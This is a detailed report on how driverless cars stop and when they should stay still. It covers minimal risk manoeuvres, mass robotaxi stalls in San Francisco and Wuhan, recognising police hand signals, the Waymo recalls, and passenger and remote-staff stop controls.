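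One proposal would permit remote driving and remote assistance only where the car can complete a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself, using a system built for that purpose. In one example, the automated driving system can handle a motorway in dry weather, and the dedicated system can bring the car to a safe stop there in rain but not in snow. A remote driver could take over when it rains, but the authorities might not permit the car on that motorway in winter.

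Under this rule, safety would no longer depend on a mobile network that the car's maker can't control, but a company could no longer use remote staff to get its cars through everything the software can't handle. The dedicated system would have to cope with the places that the designers had excluded from the ADS's domain, and Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that it would amount to a Level 4 system. The idea isn't circular, because reaching a safe stop is easier than completing a journey, but the system is unlikely to be cheap. If a company can't build one, the argument for keeping its cars out of those places seems sound.

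### Leaving a minimal risk condition

Somebody has to decide what happens to a car after it stops on the road, but Kröger and Brettin found that regulations and standards contain little guidance on this. EU rules let a fully automated car leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. The rules don't describe what to do when the cause remains.

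They listed nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, from a failed power supply to flash ice and badly behaved passengers. They worked through trees of yes-or-no questions for five of these reasons, in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. The remote operator can leave the car where it is, return it to traffic or "limp" it to a better place. Each choice has risks. A car limping from a motorway lane towards the shoulder may swerve because of the original fault, or lose its connection halfway and stop somewhere worse. Drivers who have got used to a stationary car may not expect it to move.

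A car stopped in a live lane is more likely to be hit the longer it stays there, while moving it carries a one-time risk. Suppose the car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hit each minute, and moving it to the shoulder carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash. The operator should then move it if help is more than ten minutes away. Operators won't have numbers this precise, but they need to estimate when help will arrive.

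In most of the cases that Kröger and Brettin examined, the car could reach a minimal risk condition. Many ended with a temporary return to traffic, sometimes with a partly defective ADS, which added to the operator's responsibility. There may also be cases in which neither staying nor moving is acceptable. Kröger and Brettin suggest that designers should then narrow the ODD, so that a car doesn't drive where its only available stop would be unacceptable. This rule is demanding because it could exclude motorway sections that the car can drive well. Their analysis covers private cars, and they note that a fleet must also find room on the shoulder for several cars at once.

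The most serious injury in this part of the record happened when a car moved again after stopping. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then began to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Tandon and colleagues write that the car came to a sudden stop, "which in the end caused more harm". That seems wrong, because the car dragged the woman while pulling over. Moving to the kerb is a good response to many faults, but after a collision with a person, the car should stay where it is until someone has confirmed that nobody is under it or touching it.

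### Blocked ambulances

A car that stops without hitting anyone can still cause harm by being in the way. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference by driverless cars that year, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). Some involved cars that blocked a route to an emergency or the entrance to a fire station. Others involved moving cars that drove into the crews' working area or nearly hit people and equipment, so the total includes more than bad stops.

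The problem has continued as fleets have grown. In 2026 a driverless car stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance crew until responders moved it by hand. Three people died and 14 went to hospital, though Tandon and colleagues, who describe the case, offer no evidence that the delay changed anyone's outcome. In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders, including blocked ambulances. California is introducing penalties for blocking first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*), but many emergencies can't wait nearly that long.

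### Fleets that stall together

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can go, and so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up while the cars waited.

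A small overload can cause long waits. If staff can answer 50 requests a minute and 60 arrive, 600 are unanswered after an hour, and a car that asks then will wait 12 minutes. These numbers are invented because Waymo declined to tell city officials how many remote staff it has per car. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also disrupted mobile networks, which could have delayed answers further.

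SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* instead cites company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. A count of stoppages is more plausible than a count of cars, because one car can stall several times and Bloomberg estimated the city's fleet at only a little over 1,200 ten months later.

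The consequences are clearer than the count. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Cars also blocked firefighters' way at two fires, including the substation fire. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that, in at least one case, emergency personnel spent 53 minutes on hold before they reached a Waymo representative.

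Some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that staff may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. Waymo responded to the outage by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". Fewer confirmation requests should shorten queues, but they also remove a human check that the company had added out of caution. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut power, damage roads and overload the phone network at once.

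A similar failure in China left passengers in fast traffic. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service began stopping across Wuhan at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, and that there were minor collisions. Police told AP that more than 100 cars had stopped because of a "system malfunction" and that nobody was hurt.

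The cause of the Wuhan outage isn't established. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), Tongji University professor Zhu Xichan said that lost communication between the cars and Baidu's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that a communication or algorithm fault had triggered a "safe stop" function that didn't account for many cars stopping at once.

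One passenger's account suggests that his car did not have to stop in a live lane. He told Wang that it halted on an elevated ring road and pulled off the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded. If he is right, the car could still steer and drive, and it probably first stopped where it did because of how it was designed. Zhu argued that a Level 4 car that has lost only its connection should be able to reach the roadside unaided. China reportedly suspended new robotaxi permits after the outage (Reuters, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026) and has since resumed issuing them in some cities, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*.

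### Is it safer to stop when in doubt?

Tandon and colleagues argue that "stopping is not equivalent to safety". They say the usual assumption, that a car does less harm when it moves less, holds only if everyone else can adapt to a stationary car. At a fire or a shooting, people often can't, and responders then have to clear the car away as well. Tandon and colleagues conclude that cars need to recognise authority, understand instructions and accept guidance from people. Their evidence is a table of 11 incidents, some of which appeared earlier.

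| Year given | What happened | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Car moved forward during a police stop in San Francisco | Moved |
| 2023 | About ten robotaxis stalled together in San Francisco's North Beach | In the way |
| 2023 | Robotaxis repeatedly stopped in lanes and blocked buses and streetcars | In the way |
| 2024 | Driverless cars stopped suddenly, impeding traffic and causing accidents | In the way |
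| 2024 | Car blocked emergency vehicles on the way to a mass shooting | In the way |
| 2024 | Cars drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires | Moved |
| 2024 | Car drove away from police officers | Moved |
| 2024 | Car dragged a pedestrian after a human driver had hit her | Moved |
| 2024 | Cars pulled over in a storm in Austin and partly blocked traffic | In the way |
| 2025 | Food delivery vehicle blocked a fire engine | In the way |
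| 2026 | Car obstructed an ambulance crew near a shooting in Austin | In the way |

The last column is this report's interpretation of the incidents. The paper instead assigns each incident to perception, planning or control, but without the cars' logs, those assignments are educated guesses. Five entries come from a single 2024 hearing, so the dates listed may not be when the events happened. The delivery vehicle was a small robot.

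The table shows that stopping can do harm, but it can't show that cars stop too readily, because nobody reports a car that pauses at a confusing scene and drives on ten seconds later. In four of the 11 entries, cars moved when they should have stayed still, and one of those four is the only entry that describes an injury to a particular person. An immediate stop would also have been better in the San Antonio flood.

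The proposed remote guidance helps when one car needs it, but requests can back up when many cars need help at once. In the San Francisco blackout, cars stood in junctions because they were waiting for a human to answer, and requesting help more often would have made the queue longer. On-board gesture recognition avoids this problem but is harder to build.

Stopping is most justified when the software can't determine what is immediately around the car, such as whether a person is under the wheels or how deep the water is, because any movement could cause harm. It is less justified when the sensors show a clear path but the software can't determine which rule applies, as at an unlit traffic light, because the car can usually creep through or turn off and park. In both situations, staying stopped becomes harder to justify as the minutes pass, because the danger to the car's surroundings may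 have gone while the car still blocks the road.

Operators also have to plan for many cars being unsure how to proceed at the same time. A stop that is harmless for one car can block traffic across a district when hundreds of cars do the same. An operator can limit how many cars may wait for remote help at once. When the queue reaches that limit, cars that can still drive normally would park at the kerb before reaching a junction where they might need help.

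## Obeying police officers and road workers

A car must recognize that someone wants it to stop before it can choose a good place to do so. This is difficult when officers or road workers direct traffic by hand (manual traffic control), because the order may be a few seconds of arm movement that contradicts the lights, the signs and the car's map.

To obey, the software has to find the right person among everyone near the road and judge whether that person has authority over traffic. It has to interpret the gesture or words and work out whether they are meant for this car or the one in the next lane. It also has to put the order ahead of the traffic light, and keep following it if a passing bus blocks the view of the officer. If each of these six abilities worked 97% of the time and their failures were unrelated, at least one would fail on about one order in six.

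### Judging who has authority

Tandon and colleagues describe how human drivers recognise authority from uniforms, gestures, flashing lights, barricades and temporary signs. Drivers also use eye contact and the wider situation. Any one of these cues can mislead. For example, cyclists and delivery workers also wear high-visibility vests, and a uniformed police officer may just be crossing the street.

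Genuine orders are also rare compared with other arm movements. Suppose one in 200 raised arms near the road belongs to someone directing traffic, and the software sorts raised arms correctly 97% of the time. Out of 20,000 raised arms, it would accept 97 of the 100 genuine orders, but it would also mistake 597 other raised arms for orders. About six in every seven accepted orders would be false. Context can reduce this proportion considerably, because a person standing in the middle of a junction beside a patrol car is far more likely to be directing traffic than a person at a bus stop.

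Before it reaches roadworks, the car can get some of this context through the US Department of Transportation's Work Zone Data Exchange, a common format in which road agencies publish lane closures and detours for vehicles to read. Tandon and colleagues note that its coverage is limited because it depends on local agencies taking part. A feed like this could prepare a car for a worker directing traffic, but the car still has to detect whether the worker is waving it on or signaling it to stop.

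### Reading the gesture

One common method uses a convolutional neural network, a type of model suited to images, which learns to label gestures from examples. Tandon and colleagues report that one such system recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.625 seconds to decide.

At 30 mph a car covers 8.4 metres in that time. In the earlier example, where an officer comes into view 40 metres ahead, the car had about 1.9 seconds before it needed to brake fully on a dry road. Reading the gesture would take a third of that, leaving about 1.3 seconds for everything else. On a wet road, where the car had three quarters of a second, about an eighth of a second would remain.

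If the software read the gesture three times and took the majority answer, the error rate would fall from 3% to about 0.3%, provided the errors were unrelated. But they would probably be related, since low sun behind an officer can spoil every reading. Three readings would also take nearly 1.9 seconds, which is all the time available on a dry road. It makes more sense for the car to slow early and check the gesture while braking, as suggested earlier.

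The 97% figure comes from tests in controlled conditions with a limited, standard set of gestures. Tandon and colleagues say it is unclear how well such methods work in smoke or bad weather, or when an officer is partly hidden, all of which are common at emergencies. Officers also improvise, and pointing with one hand while holding a radio in the other may not match anything in the training data.

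Vision-language models, which process images and text together, can take in more of the scene. For instance, they might connect a raised palm with the crashed car behind it. Tandon and colleagues report that these models improve reasoning about context but still struggle to interpret pedestrians' moving gestures and are prone to errors in scenes unlike their training data.

Spoken orders need different training data. Two datasets, Talk2Car and doScenes, pair natural-language instructions with driving scenes. Researchers have used such data to build models that can locate an object a speaker mentions or plan a path for an instruction such as "pull over at the curb". But they trained and tested these models in simulated or constrained settings, and Tandon and colleagues note that current systems largely assume that instructions are valid and unambiguous. That assumption may be reasonable when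 a passenger is choosing where to get out, but bystanders also shout at crash scenes, so a car there can't assume that every instruction it hears is valid.

Some commercial robotaxis can already respond to traffic officers' gestures. As evidence, Tandon and colleagues cite a review of first-responder protocols by TÜV SÜD, a German testing company. They don't report how often the cars respond correctly, so this evidence doesn't show that the ability is reliable.

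One proposal is for the perception software to give the planner two confidence estimates, one for what the gesture means and one for whether the person making it has the authority to direct traffic. Keeping these separate seems right, because the two kinds of doubt call for different responses. If the gesture clearly means "stop" but the person may be a prankster, the car can slow down and look for a uniform or a patrol car. If a uniformed officer makes an unclear gesture, the car should probably stop and wait for the officer to repeat it. A single combined score could be the same in both cases, so the planner could not use it to choose between these responses.

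### Whose turn it is, and what the order overrides

An officer at a junction often holds back one stream of traffic with one arm while waving on another. The car has to work out which gesture is meant for it from the direction of the arm, the way the officer is facing and which vehicles have just moved.

From a distance, it is hard for a car to tell whether an officer is signalling to it or to the car beside it. If lanes are 3.5 metres wide, the officer sees two cars side by side as only about 5 degrees apart at 40 metres, and about 19 degrees apart at 10 metres. The signal is therefore easiest to interpret when the car has the least room left to stop. A car that wrongly obeys a neighbour's "stop" loses a few seconds, but one that wrongly obeys a neighbour's "go" may drive into crossing traffic.

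Once the software has accepted the order, the planner has to rank it above the traffic light. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* raises two awkward cases. Someone who isn't an officer might wave the car through a red light, or an officer might direct it toward a highway where it isn't allowed to drive.

In the second case, an officer legitimately orders the car onto a highway outside its operational design domain, the conditions its makers have approved it to drive in. A human driver would take the highway. A driverless car may block the road the officer is trying to clear if it refuses, but obeying would take it into unapproved conditions. It might instead leave the junction and park at the first safe place before the highway, but only if its planner can treat "leave this junction" as a separate goal from "follow this road".

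### The manual traffic control recall

Researchers studying gestures gave little attention to a car's ability to remember an order, but that ability appears to have failed in the collision that led to Waymo's recall of November 2026. The car had followed an officer's directions, but the officer was then "temporarily obstructed", according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

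Claims Journal doesn't specify whether the officer had told the car to stop or to go, what the car hit or whether anyone was hurt. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Together, these accounts suggest that the car stopped as ordered, lost sight of the officer and moved off while the order was still in effect. If so, a better gesture classifier wouldn't have prevented the collision, because the car had read the gesture correctly.

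Software could make this mistake when something blocks its sensors' view of the officer. Many tracking programs keep an object for a short time after the sensors lose it, then delete it. A 12-metre bus passing at 10 mph hides an officer standing behind it for just under three seconds. If the program deletes the officer after one second, and it stored the stop order only as a property of the officer, it deletes the order too. The car's next plan then follows the traffic light, which may be green.

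One remedy is for the software to store an order separately from its record of the person who gave it, so that an order to stop applies until the car receives a valid release, even if the officer is no longer in view.

A car that loses sight of an officer should treat an order to stop as still in force, but not an order to go. If a lorry hides an officer who has waved the car on, the officer may have since changed the signal. A car that hasn't yet entered the junction should wait until it can see the officer again. One that is already halfway across should usually finish crossing with care, since stopping there would leave it in the path of other traffic.

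The recall covers 4,488 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, which Rivers takes to be the entire fleet. Waymo completed the repair, a software update, on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November.

According to Claims Journal, Waymo says it wants its cars to respond better to manual commands from police and other emergency personnel at junctions. In a statement quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, the company said it filed this recall and another about closed freeway lanes to "strengthen" how its system handles both situations. It called the recalls "standard steps" in validating and refining its technology, and said its data confirm that its cars make roads safer.

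Waymo's crash record matters to an overall judgement of its cars, but it is little evidence about this fault, since most trips never involve an officer directing traffic. Waymo's public statements also do not specify what the update changed. If the cars now keep track of a hidden officer for ten seconds instead of one, they could still fail when a lorry blocks their view for a minute. If they now wait until they are signalled to go, they should handle the lorry but might wait too long after an officer has left. Waymo's repair for the school-bus fault is a reason for caution, because Claims Journal reports that most of the violations NHTSA is now investigating came after that repair.

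### The traffic break on I-280

Officers can also give orders with their vehicles. In a traffic break, officers in one or more patrol cars switch on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. Hogan explains that this creates a gap in the traffic ahead where crews can remove debris or deal with a crash.

A Waymo car encountered such a break by the California Highway Patrol (CHP) on northbound I-280, near John Daly Boulevard. Potter dates this to 6 November in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. Rivers places it a day after three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone. The recall documents date an incident matching that description to 9 November, so Rivers may have meant 10 November.

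The CHP confirmed the main events. Officers had closed lanes to clear debris, and several moved their patrol cars to block the Waymo car, which eventually rejoined the line of traffic. The agency said it had no contact with Waymo about the incident, before or after it.

According to Potter, video shot from the first row of waiting traffic shows the Waymo car edging towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitating, then a patrol car swerving into the gap. Rivers adds that the Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder. Potter found no report of a citation.

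The car probably failed to recognise the patrol cars' movements as an order. Overtaking is an ordinary choice for a planner that detects only slow vehicles and an open space beside them. The hesitation may reflect some uncertainty in the software about the order, although a car will also hesitate when a gap may be too narrow. It eventually stayed behind the patrol cars because they had blocked its way, which shows that its collision avoidance worked but not that it recognised the order.

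Hogan doubts the outcome would have been very bad, since Waymo's cars are good at not hitting things. But he points out that a car that drives through a traffic break enters a road that workers believe is effectively closed. Someone picking up debris in a live lane relies on no traffic coming at all, which protects them better than each car's ability to brake in time. California's regulators cited the incident, among others, when they banned Waymo from the state's freeways.

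The car may have met the traffic break on 6 November, the day Waymo completed the manual traffic control update. Even if it did, the incident is weak evidence about whether the update worked, because the recall concerned commands at junctions.

### "Stop Waymo"

In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancé were about five minutes into a ride along Highway 101 towards San Francisco when their Waymo car reached a construction zone. Slade said the car first tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up (ABC7 Los Angeles, *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026). He said a highway patrol car began to chase it, with somebody shouting "Stop Waymo" over and over.

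Slade told KPIX-TV that the car was doing 70 mph towards what he and his fiancé took to be trucks, and that "No one was picking up" (The Washington Times, 2026). The car eventually left the freeway and stopped in a residential neighbourhood, where a company representative called the car and the couple got out. Waymo offered them three free rides worth up to $40 each.

Official records support part of Slade's account. Waymo acknowledged in its filing with NHTSA that its cars could "enter and drive at speed in freeway construction zones", and ABC7 Los Angeles reports that records show seven such cases on Bay Area roads in a single day that month. Slade's ride fits that description, but his word is the only evidence for the chase, the shouting, the 70 mph speed and the unanswered calls. According to ABC7 Los Angeles, Waymo replied that it had identified improvements for construction zones and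 restricted freeway access while it made them. In that reply, Waymo neither confirmed nor disputed what he said about the police.

If somebody did shout at the car, it's far from clear that the car could have recognised the order. Its microphones would have had to pick out the words over wind and tyre noise at highway speed. "Waymo" also identifies the company, not the individual car, so several cars within earshot could have responded to the order. A patrol car following closely with its lights on would have been a much clearer signal.

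Stopping immediately might not have been safe either, because the car could have blocked construction vehicles among the cones. A human driver might reasonably have slowed right down and taken the next exit. This car did eventually leave the freeway, but according to Slade it sped up first, and nothing in the published accounts shows that it left because of the police.

Scott Moura of the University of California, Berkeley, told ABC7 Los Angeles that road agencies are feeding construction data into exchanges that connect to vehicles. That data could help a car avoid a planned closure like this one, but it is much less likely to include a traffic break that officers start because debris has just fallen on the road.

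### What responders can do now

When a car doesn't respond to gestures or shouting, an officer has few options, and each takes time or people away from the emergency.

| Means | What it can achieve | What can delay or prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone hotline | Remote staff can advise the car to move or stay put | The officer has to find the number and reach a person |
| Two-way voice link in the car | The officer can talk to staff without looking up a number | The officer has to be next to the car, so it must already have stopped |
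| Manual takeover | The officer drives the car away | The software has to give up control, and the car needs a steering wheel and pedals |
| Blocking with patrol cars | Stops a moving car without the company's help | Officers need spare vehicles and have to put them in the car's path |

Few response times have been published, and those come from periods of unusual disruption, such as the 53 minutes on hold during the San Francisco blackout. An ordinary call is presumably answered much faster, but even a 30-second wait is too long when the car is moving, because in that time it travels about 400 metres at 30 mph or 870 metres at 65 mph. A hotline is therefore useful mainly for a car that has already stopped in the wrong place.

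Reaching a person doesn't guarantee that the car will move or stop. One robotaxi company told US lawmakers that its remote operators advise the software only when it requests help, and do not "control, steer, or drive". If the software makes a mistake with high confidence, it may not request help. Tandon and colleagues describe several cases of cars stopping in the middle of traffic where police couldn't get them to move without going through remote staff.

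In the Austin shooting case described earlier, responders took manual control of the car and steered it out of the ambulance crew's way. But San Francisco's transport agency has complained that officers have to go through a complex process before they can take over. Some of that complexity is deliberate, since a procedure that lets any officer drive the car away in seconds could also help a thief. A company could shorten the process by having remote staff verify the officer and unlock the controls, but the officer would again have to wait for somebody to answer.

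According to Potter, the officers on I-280 improvised. Training can save time by teaching officers whom to call, how to tell that the car's software is no longer in control, and which signals the software is most likely to recognise. It would have to cover each company's procedures and keep up with software updates.

California's rules on emergency directives give responders a more formal way to reach operators. A message sent straight to the fleet could keep cars away from a scene before an officer has to deal with them one at a time. It is less useful when the incident has only just begun and the officer who would have to send the message is busy in the junction.

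## Stop requests from passengers and remote staff

The software can recognise a passenger's stop request more easily than an officer's gesture, but the request may not show how urgent the stop is. A passenger who smells smoke in the cabin can't wait for a free space at the kerb, but may press the same button as one who has only changed his mind about where to eat.

### What a passenger can press

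Waymo's *In-car features*, Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) and Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) describe each company's controls. The Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. The details for Baidu's Apollo Go may be out of date because they come from *Comparing Robotaxis*, which the law professor Smith wrote after riding in Apollo Go and Waymo cars in early 2025.

| Service | Control | What happens |
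|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Pull over, in the app or on the screen | The car looks for a safe spot, and the rider can cancel |
| Waymo | Support, in the app or on the screen | A call to an agent, who can order a pull-over |
| Zoox | Pull Over, on the screen | An agent confirms the request, then the car pulls over when it is safe |
| Zoox | Emergency Call Button overhead | A call to Zoox, not to 911; the agent can have the car pull over |
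| Tesla Cybercab | Pull Over, in the app or on the screen | The car stops at the roadside as soon as it safely can |
| Tesla Cybercab | STOP button between the ceiling lights | The same pull-over, plus a call to support |
| Tesla Cybercab | Door lever, pulled all the way up | The car stops in its lane, though at high speed it may pull over instead |
| Apollo Go | SOS or general support, on the screen | General support connects to an agent; Smith didn't try SOS |

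Of the controls covered here, only the Cybercab's door lever lets a passenger order an in-lane stop, and it does so by opening the door while the car is moving. Tesla recommends using it when a passenger is in imminent danger or the car hasn't stopped after a pull-over request, and warns that ending a trip improperly can cause serious injury or death. The button marked STOP only makes the car search for a place to pull over, so someone who presses it in an emergency may be alarmed when the car keeps going.

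In 2025, according to Not a Tesla App, Tesla's Model Y robotaxis had a "Stop in Lane" button on the main screen for the employee in the front passenger seat. Riders had only the "Pull Over" and "Support" options.

Zoox's confirmation step filters out accidental presses, but it takes time and depends on a working phone link. The manual doesn't explain whether the car pulls over anyway if the agent can't get through. On Waymo's in-car screen, the pull-over option is under the cabin preferences, where riders also set the temperature, which is a poor place for it if a passenger is frightened and her phone is dead.

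Apollo Go passengers could change their destination in the app, but Smith found no other way to make the car stop early. He didn't ask an agent to stop it, and the agent he reached spoke only Chinese. None of the three companies' instructions include a spoken stop command, so shouting "stop" probably works only if an agent is on the line.

*Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019), from an industry group called the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, recommends that a car receiving an emergency request first look for an immediately available place to stop outside the traffic lanes. If there isn't one, the car should make a controlled stop in its path, and it could then stay there until someone such as the fleet operator authorises it to move. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for Passenger-Initiated Emergency Trip Interruption* (2020) is less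 strict. It recommends an emergency stop, an emergency call or both, so a call button alone would satisfy it. It also acknowledges that the industry hasn't agreed how much control passengers should have.

### Jeremy Clarkson's Cybercab ride

In November 2026 the British broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson described two Tesla robotaxi bookings in Texas in his *Sunday Times* column. According to Potter's *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride*, the first car stopped around the corner from the pickup point and stayed there while its onboard assistant said the car was moving. The second, a Cybercab, drove normally at first, then ran red lights and braked hard for obstacles that Clarkson says weren't there.

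When the car reached Clarkson's destination, it kept driving, with a message that it was searching for a safe place to pull over. It passed several places that he thought were suitable. Al Bayan's *تاكسي تسلا ذاتي القيادة يتمرد على إعلامي «توب غير» ويرفض التوقف* (2026) adds that the car did not open its doors when asked. Clarkson wrote that he was genuinely worried for about ten minutes.

This is one rider's report, and Potter's article includes no reply from Tesla. Without the car's logs, nobody outside the company can tell why the car rejected those places. The planner's criteria for a stopping place may have been very strict, or the map may have marked the kerb as forbidden. False detections could also explain two of the rider's complaints. If the software was detecting obstacles on an empty road, it may also have been detecting them in empty parking spaces.

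Potter doesn't mention whether Clarkson touched Pull Over, the STOP button or the door lever. If he didn't, the ride was a failed drop-off, and we can learn little from it about the emergency controls. Pressing STOP would probably have started the same kind of search. Pulling the door lever should have stopped the car in its lane, but a first-time rider would have had to know that.

A rider in Dallas had a similar experience in April 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH*. His Tesla robotaxi missed an exit and displayed a message that it was finding a safe place to pull over. He said traffic was passing at 80 to 90 mph. A support agent came on the line, but the call dropped seconds later.

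### How far a car travels while it searches

At 25 mph a car covers 11.2 metres a second, so it travels about 670 metres if it searches for a place to pull over for a minute. If it brakes gently in its lane from the same speed, it stops in about 21 metres and less than four seconds. Smith reports waits of "multiple minutes and multiple city blocks" after asking a Waymo car to end a ride early. A car would travel 2 kilometres in three minutes at a constant 25 mph, though in city traffic it spends part of that time stopped at lights.

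The length of the search depends heavily on how selective the software is. Suppose a possible stopping place comes up every 50 metres and the software accepts one in five. The car travels 250 metres on average before stopping, and about one search in 18 lasts longer than a minute. If the software accepts only one place in 20, the average rises to a kilometre and about half the searches last longer than a minute. An engineer who tightens the standard to avoid blocking a cycle lane may not notice this effect, because each rejection looks sensible by itself.

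Software can limit the search for a stopping place by accepting less suitable places as time passes. It might look for a legal parking space first, accept a loading bay after 20 seconds, and stop in a quiet lane after 40. The wait would also be easier for passengers if the screen showed where the car was heading, because a "searching" message looks the same whether the car is about to find a place or never will.

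### When the car should stop at once

A passenger usually has better information than the software about the cabin, but worse information about the traffic. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's examples of emergencies include a fire in the cabin and a threat of violence between passengers. In either case, another half-minute in the car could be worse than stopping in a slow city lane. The choice is harder on a freeway, because a passenger escaping smoke may step out in front of a lorry.

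In a medical emergency, whether the car should stop as fast as possible depends on the help the passenger needs. If a passenger is choking, a quick stop may make it easier for a companion to help. Someone alone with chest pain gains little from stopping in the middle lane, because an ambulance crew needs to be able to reach the car. In that case, the car should stop somewhere accessible while an agent calls for help, or in some cases continue to a nearby hospital.

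Staff may also have to decide what to do when a passenger doesn't answer. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who was riding home late at night when Los Angeles firefighters opened the door and asked if he was OK. If staff assumed that silent passengers were asleep, they would avoid such calls but miss some strokes. Silence after a crash is stronger evidence of an emergency. Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* describes how a car that detects a collision stops in its lane and opens a call, and how staff dial 911 if nobody responds.

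Stopping can be the wrong response when the threat comes from outside the car. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* covers riders in this position. Waymo told the site that riders can call 911 through its app, which also alerts support staff, or change the destination. A passenger whose car is surrounded by people needs a way to get it moving, which a stop control can't provide.

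Accidental activation is also a risk. The accessibility company Evinced describes a Zoox ride by Lucy Greco, a blind passenger who tried to read the Braille label on the emergency call button and set it off with a light touch. The only result was an awkward conversation. If the same touch had stopped the car in its lane, the driver behind might have hit it. If one ride in 10,000 ended with an accidental in-lane stop, Waymo's California service would have had about 150 such stops in September 2026.

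The consortium suggests warning labels, careful placement and controls that require two motions. These measures also make the control harder to use for people with weak hands or poor sight, so designers have to test them with those passengers. MOIA, a robotaxi developer owned by Volkswagen, has separate buttons for support and SOS/Stop, and riders who misuse them may lose their place in its test programme. This penalty may deter pranks, but it could also make a frightened rider hesitate.

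Passengers can have good reason to want a ride to end, as Elliot Slade did when his Waymo car drove into a construction zone on Highway 101. A nervous passenger may well demand an immediate stop in a tunnel, but cases like Slade's weaken the argument that panic is a reason to refuse such stops. When passengers are right that the software is driving badly, they have less reason to trust it to choose where to stop. An emergency stop therefore needs to be partly independent of the main planner, for example through the connection to a separate checker described earlier.

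The best arrangement is probably two clearly different controls. Pull Over would give the car about a minute to find a place to stop. Emergency Stop would give it perhaps ten seconds, or about 110 metres at 25 mph, and then stop it in its lane. The limit could be longer on a freeway with a usable shoulder, but there should always be a limit.

### What remote staff are able to do

Remote workers' powers over the car vary by company and role. According to Smith, Baidu's remote drivers work in Wuhan with vehicle-like controls and can steer, brake and accelerate an Apollo Go car. Waymo's remote assistants advise the software and, the company says, don't direct steering, braking or acceleration in real time. But the Waymo customer support agent Smith called was able to order the car to pull over. Zoox tells its riders that support staff can stop the robotaxi.

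A worker who cannot drive the car may still be able to end its trip. In May 2026 Waymo cut a ride short after its operations team learned of a planned protest. Benzinga's *Waymo's Solution After Cutting A Ride Short* reports that the passenger had to walk back to his hotel with his wife, who has difficulty walking long distances. A place where the car is safe can still be a bad place to leave its passengers, though Waymo may have been right to keep the car away from the protest.

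Tesla's staff can also give control to someone at the scene. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* describes a panel on the Cybercab's touchscreen with a joystick and a stop button. First responders are supposed to call Tesla and show a badge to unlock it. Two people who found the panel couldn't move their cars with it, which is somewhat reassuring, but a passenger who needs to stop the car can't use the stop button either.

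### How many cars each person handles

In February 2026 US Senator Edward J. Markey began an inquiry into remote assistance and wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox (Carrier Management, 2026). His office published the findings on 31 March as *Remote Backseat Operators*, with a letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The findings describe large differences between the companies in staff qualifications, response times and use of overseas workers. An inquiry by one senator's office doesn't bind the companies as a regulator's order would.

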